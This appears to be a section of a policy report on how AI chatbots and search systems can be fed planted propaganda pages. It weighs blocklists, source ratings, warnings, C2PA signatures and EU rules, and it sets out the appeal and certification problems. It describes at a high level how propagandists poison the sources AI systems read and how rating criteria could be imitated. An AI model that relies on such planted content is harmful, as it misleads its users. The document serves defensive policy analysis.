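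The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests cover copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office won't check whether a model used any particular work. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

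Better compliance might still not change much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University, compares data transparency rules to nutrition labels and argues that they often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure work. Few users will read a list of domains, and its readers would mainly be publishers' lawyers, researchers and rival developers. The summaries do not keep any source out of the training data, so they give the Commission little influence over what a model learns.

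### Blocking and rating sources

The simplest rule at the search stage is a blocklist. The EU already bans RT and Sputnik, and an AI company could extend that ban to the Pravda network and known copies. This is quick and inexpensive, and it stops answers from citing the blocked sites. But it does much less to keep those sites' claims out of the answers, as the Global Disinformation Index found when it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. A blocklist based on sanctions also lets governments choose which sites are blocked.

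Ratings go further because they sort all sources, not only the worst. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites out of 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. In September 2026 the company extended its chatbot to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the UK. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*, reports that the chatbot answers only from about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard rates as generally reliable, and that the publishers it cites receive a share of revenue. ChatEurope, an EU-funded media project, also runs a chatbot that uses only vetted news articles.

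Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) and found that raters mostly agree on which sites are reliable. So a rating isn't just one firm's opinion, at least for the average site.

Ratings have had little effect on human readers. In 2022 Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that giving Americans a browser extension with NewsGuard's scores did not measurably improve the news most of them read. Readers could ignore the scores, but an AI system that uses ratings as a filter applies them to every answer. A low score then comes close to banning a source, and the user may never know that it was left out.

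### What a filter gets wrong

Suppose an AI company's search index contains 10,000 websites, and 100 of them are planted. A filter catches 90% of the planted sites and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

| | Planted sites | Honest sites |
|---|---|---|
| In the index | 100 | 9,900 |
| Removed | 90 | 198 |
| Left | 10 | 9,702 |

The filter cuts planted sites from 1% of the index to 0.1%, but 69% of the 288 sites it removes are honest. Honest sites outnumber planted ones by 99 to 1, so even with a small error rate, the filter removes more honest sites than planted ones.

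A filter for planted sites will wrongly remove small, new outlets more often than large, established ones, because it has to look for the things planted sites have in common, such as few readers, a recent start, unnamed authors and a lot of translated text. A Turkmen-language website run by exiled journalists might have all four, while the BBC has none. If the filter removes the exiles' site, a search in Turkmen will return even more state media, which strengthens a government that controls its press. Wrongly removing a local newspaper may also leave a data void that propagandists can fill.

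An AI company could have people check the 288 flagged sites, which is far less work than checking 10,000. If the reviewers restored 90% of the honest sites and mistakenly restored 5% of the planted ones (both rates are invented), about 20 honest sites and about 85 planted ones would stay removed. The company could also rank doubtful sites lower instead of removing them, so they would still turn up when nothing better existed. That would help the Turkmen site, but also a planted page about an event nobody else has covered.

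A right to appeal does little for a site that doesn't know it has been excluded. A publisher that an AI search system leaves out may notice only that visitors have stopped coming. It would need to be told that it was excluded and why, get a decision within days from someone who didn't make the original one, and have some assurance that every company using the list will hear about the correction. Even a quick appeal can come too late for training data, because the site will be missing until the company trains another model. That is a reason to tell publishers before training, or to filter training data only when the evidence is strong, although any planted text that gets through will also remain until the company trains another model.

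### Warnings, and better pages

A system can also warn users when it finds little reliable information. Google has placed warnings above some ordinary search results when they seemed unreliable or were changing quickly. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Ronald Robertson and colleagues tested 1.4 million searches and got a warning on about 1% of them. Warnings about unreliable results were especially rare, appeared inconsistently across nearly identical searches, and stopped appearing in August 2024. The researchers' own model identified at least 29 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked.

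Chatbots can give such warnings more easily than search engines, because they write the answer and can say that it rests on a single unconfirmed report. Claude did this with the Russian Defence Ministry's claim about Volnoye. But such warnings are far from universal. Radiodays Europe notes that the assistants in the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 audit declined to answer less than 1% of the time. One told Radio France's testers in May 2025 that Francis was pope, weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him.

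Warnings would also fail if there were too many of them. Criticising the EU's draft rules on labelling deepfakes, the EBU (2026) argues that if warnings appear everywhere, "people will stop noticing them". People would presumably also stop noticing a chatbot's warnings if it doubted every answer. Warnings once again leave the company that runs the search to judge what counts as a good source, though the user can at least see the warning and disagree.

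Filling a data void takes longer than warning about it, but the result lasts. AI models were more likely to reject a fabrication if even one certified fact-checker had debunked it. This suggests that paying a reporter to spend a day debunking the invented Danish pilot could make several chatbots less likely to repeat the story, and the article would still be available when companies trained their next models.

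Advertising wouldn't normally pay for this, because almost nobody wants to read about a pilot who doesn't exist. The money would have to come from public funds or AI companies, and whoever pays gains a say over which subjects get covered. Funders can also withdraw their money, as the US government did from Radio Free Asia in 2025. The broadcaster, one of the few independent sources of news in Uyghur, suspended its news production that October.

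### What a signature proves

The best-known technical proposal is C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a photo, video or other file. It takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Some Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras and Google's newer phones can sign photos, and OpenAI attaches the record to images its models generate. It works like this:

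1. The publisher's software turns the file into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel or letter.
2. The software signs the hash, together with details such as the date, using a secret key that only the publisher holds.
3. A certificate issuer that has checked the publisher's identity vouches that a matching public key belongs to it.
4. Anyone who receives the file can compute the hash again and use the public key to check the signature. If both match, the holder of the secret key signed this exact file, and nobody has changed it since.

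Digital signatures would be useful against forgeries. The Russian campaign Doppelgänger has imitated the websites of Le Monde and Der Spiegel, but it couldn't produce either paper's signature. An AI system that checked signatures could tell the copy from the original without judging what the article said.

But the signature doesn't show whether the article is true. RT could validly sign everything it publishes. The journal that published the Roundup review could have signed it in 2000, and the signature would still prove today that the text is exactly what the journal published. It wouldn't show that Monsanto staff helped write the review, or that the journal has since retracted it, unless the system also checked for updates.

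A signature can also give the wrong origin if someone fools the device that makes it. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

A signature covers only the publisher's exact words, and an AI intermediary replaces those words with its own, so a signed article can still lead to a false summary. Checking signatures helps the system choose what to read, but it doesn't help users who read only the answer, unless the answer links to the signed page. Signatures have also been adopted mostly for pictures and video so far, while most of what chatbots read is text.

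The AI Act addresses provenance by requiring companies to mark what their models produce so that software can recognise it. The rule has applied since August 2026 to new systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A crawler could use the marks to spot machine-written pages. But a propagandist can avoid them by running an open model without the marking or having another model reword the text, so honest users would be easier to identify than dishonest ones.

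As long as signatures are optional, C2PA gives nobody much power. That would change if AI systems began giving priority to signed pages. Small publishers would then need a certificate to be read, and the organisations that issue certificates could refuse to issue one. The exiled journalists might have good reasons not to tell an issuer who they are.

### What broadcasters want, and what they have got

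The EBU (2025), together with the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, demanded that AI companies use news only with permission, recognise its value, and make the original source visible and easy to reach. It also asked them to reflect a range of news media and discuss standards with publishers. A later campaign put the first demand more bluntly, as "No consent – no content", according to FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN*.

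The companies have mostly answered with general assurances. When the BBC published its first audit in early 2025, OpenAI said it helped users discover good journalism through summaries, quotations, clear links and attribution. Covering the larger EBU study, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had described made-up answers as a problem they were trying to fix, and that Google invited feedback on Gemini. None of these statements commits a company to a standard that an outsider could test. The companies have done more about permission and payment, but through private licences with selected publishers.

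The EU's Court of Justice may soon decide part of the question of consent, in a case that Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, brought against Google over Gemini's use of its articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the court that a chatbot makes online use of a press publication when it retrieves an article to answer a question, but that training a model is not such a use. The court often follows such advice but doesn't have to. If it agrees, the EU's special right for press publishers could apply to retrieval, though whether a particular use needs permission would still depend on the circumstances.

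Requiring AI systems to link to their sources would let suspicious readers check an answer and let auditors check thousands of them. Requiring publishers' consent before AI systems use their work would give publishers bargaining power, but, like the blocking of crawlers, it could leave those systems with worse sources.

### Letting outsiders look

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts it under the EU's strictest rules for online services. The designation is for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search has 159.1 million. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Google Search and Bing have had the same duties since 2023.

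Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' health, and take steps to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit every year. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the law names harm to media pluralism as a risk, so OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources.

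The duty to give researchers access to data may be the most valuable one. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks, and other researchers have a right to the service's publicly accessible data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its access as an approved researcher to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. With a random, anonymised sample of real questions, a researcher could estimate how often ordinary users get answers based on planted pages, which none of the audits of Russian propaganda could do.

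Companies may resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that most people use it as a chatbot and that it can answer without searching. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this. An answer based only on training data could therefore escape the rules that apply to the same answer when it comes from a web search.

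Outside testers such as Full Fact don't need the company's permission, and they have the advantage that the company doesn't know the questions in advance. They can count wrong answers but usually can't find out why the answers were wrong.

Incident reports could help keep what AI reads trustworthy. The AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents, and the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But the duty covers events such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a planted story would probably not qualify. A useful report on the false video about James Talarico would list the pages that misled each system, the number of answers that drew on them, and the changes the company made, so that other companies could check for the same pages. When NPR found false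 answers, by contrast, Google updated some of them, but the public learned little about the cause.

### Who certifies the certifiers?

The strongest objection to source ratings and blocklists is that whoever decides which sources an AI system trusts has much of the power these measures are supposed to limit. That person or organization can shape millions of answers by editing a list, without having to get past the filter as a propagandist would. Existing disputes show what this could mean.

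In 2024 the British magazine UnHerd said it had lost most of the advertising income it expected because the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) gave it a poor rating. GDI reviewed the rating and kept it, objecting to some of the magazine's writers on transgender issues. NewsGuard had given UnHerd 92.5 out of 100, slightly more than The New York Times. The two raters were measuring different things, and an AI company that used only GDI's list would have dropped a magazine that NewsGuard considered highly reliable.

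Raters can also come under political pressure. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, whom Donald Trump later chose to lead the US communications regulator, wrote to Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, accusing them of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and asking about their work with the ratings firm NewsGuard. A government that can't order an AI company to favour friendly news outlets may still be able to intimidate the firm that rates those outlets.

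Using several competing raters is the most promising response. In the earlier example of 10,000 websites, assume that three raters each catch 90% of planted sites and wrongly flag 2% of honest ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If the AI company removes only sites that at least two raters flag, it removes 97 planted sites and about 12 honest ones. With a single rater, it would remove 90 planted sites and 198 honest ones. Requiring two flags also prevents any one rater from getting a site removed alone.

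Real raters won't do this well, because their mistakes aren't independent. They look at similar features and read one another's work, so all three may distrust the Turkmen site for the same reasons. The close agreement that Hause Lin and colleagues found is a good sign for the quality of ratings, but it also means that adding raters removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. A second rater helps most if its staff, funding and languages differ from the first's.

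Publishing the criteria for a rating makes the rating easier to challenge, but it also lets propagandists see what to imitate. They can use a language model to add a corrections policy and a page of invented editors to their sites in minutes, so the weakest criteria are those a rater can check by looking only at the site itself. Fact-checking a sample of a site's claims is harder to fool, but costs far more.

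Users could choose who rates the sources their AI reads, much as Google now lets people pick preferred news sources. This would reduce the power of any one rater, but people could choose one that favors their views. Most would probably keep the default, so whoever sets it would retain most of the influence.

Appeals are the least developed part. UnHerd could appeal only to the organisation that had rated it. If a social network removes someone's post, the DSA lets them take the dispute to a certified outside body, but this right applies to online platforms, not search engines. A publisher that ChatGPT's search leaves out has no equivalent right, even after the designation. Extending the right to search engines would be a modest change, and it would cover blocklists no matter who compiled them.

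The EBU wants to rely on another group, institutions that are already accountable to the public. In July 2026 it asked a UN meeting to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national rules on AI, Advanced Television reports. Its members would benefit from that, and public broadcasters are only as independent as their governments allow. In 2020 international election observers found that Poland's TVP, an EBU member, had served as a campaign tool for the incumbent president. A permanent place on a list of trusted sources would have made TVP more valuable to the politicians who controlled it. At the UN meeting, Tanya Perelmuter of the Fondation Abeona argued that "trust architecture" shouldn't be left to unelected private companies. That is a fair point against NewsGuard and OpenAI, but TVP's record shows that elected governments can't always be trusted with it either.

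The objection is much weaker against measures that exclude nobody. Training summaries, signatures, source links and samples of answers for researchers give people more information to judge by, and nobody has to decide what is true. Because they exclude nobody, these measures also offer less protection, since a planted page can be fully disclosed and correctly cited and still fool the person who asked. A cautious company could therefore block only the few networks that several independent investigations have exposed. It could rank the far larger number of doubtful sites lower and tell users when an answer depends on one.
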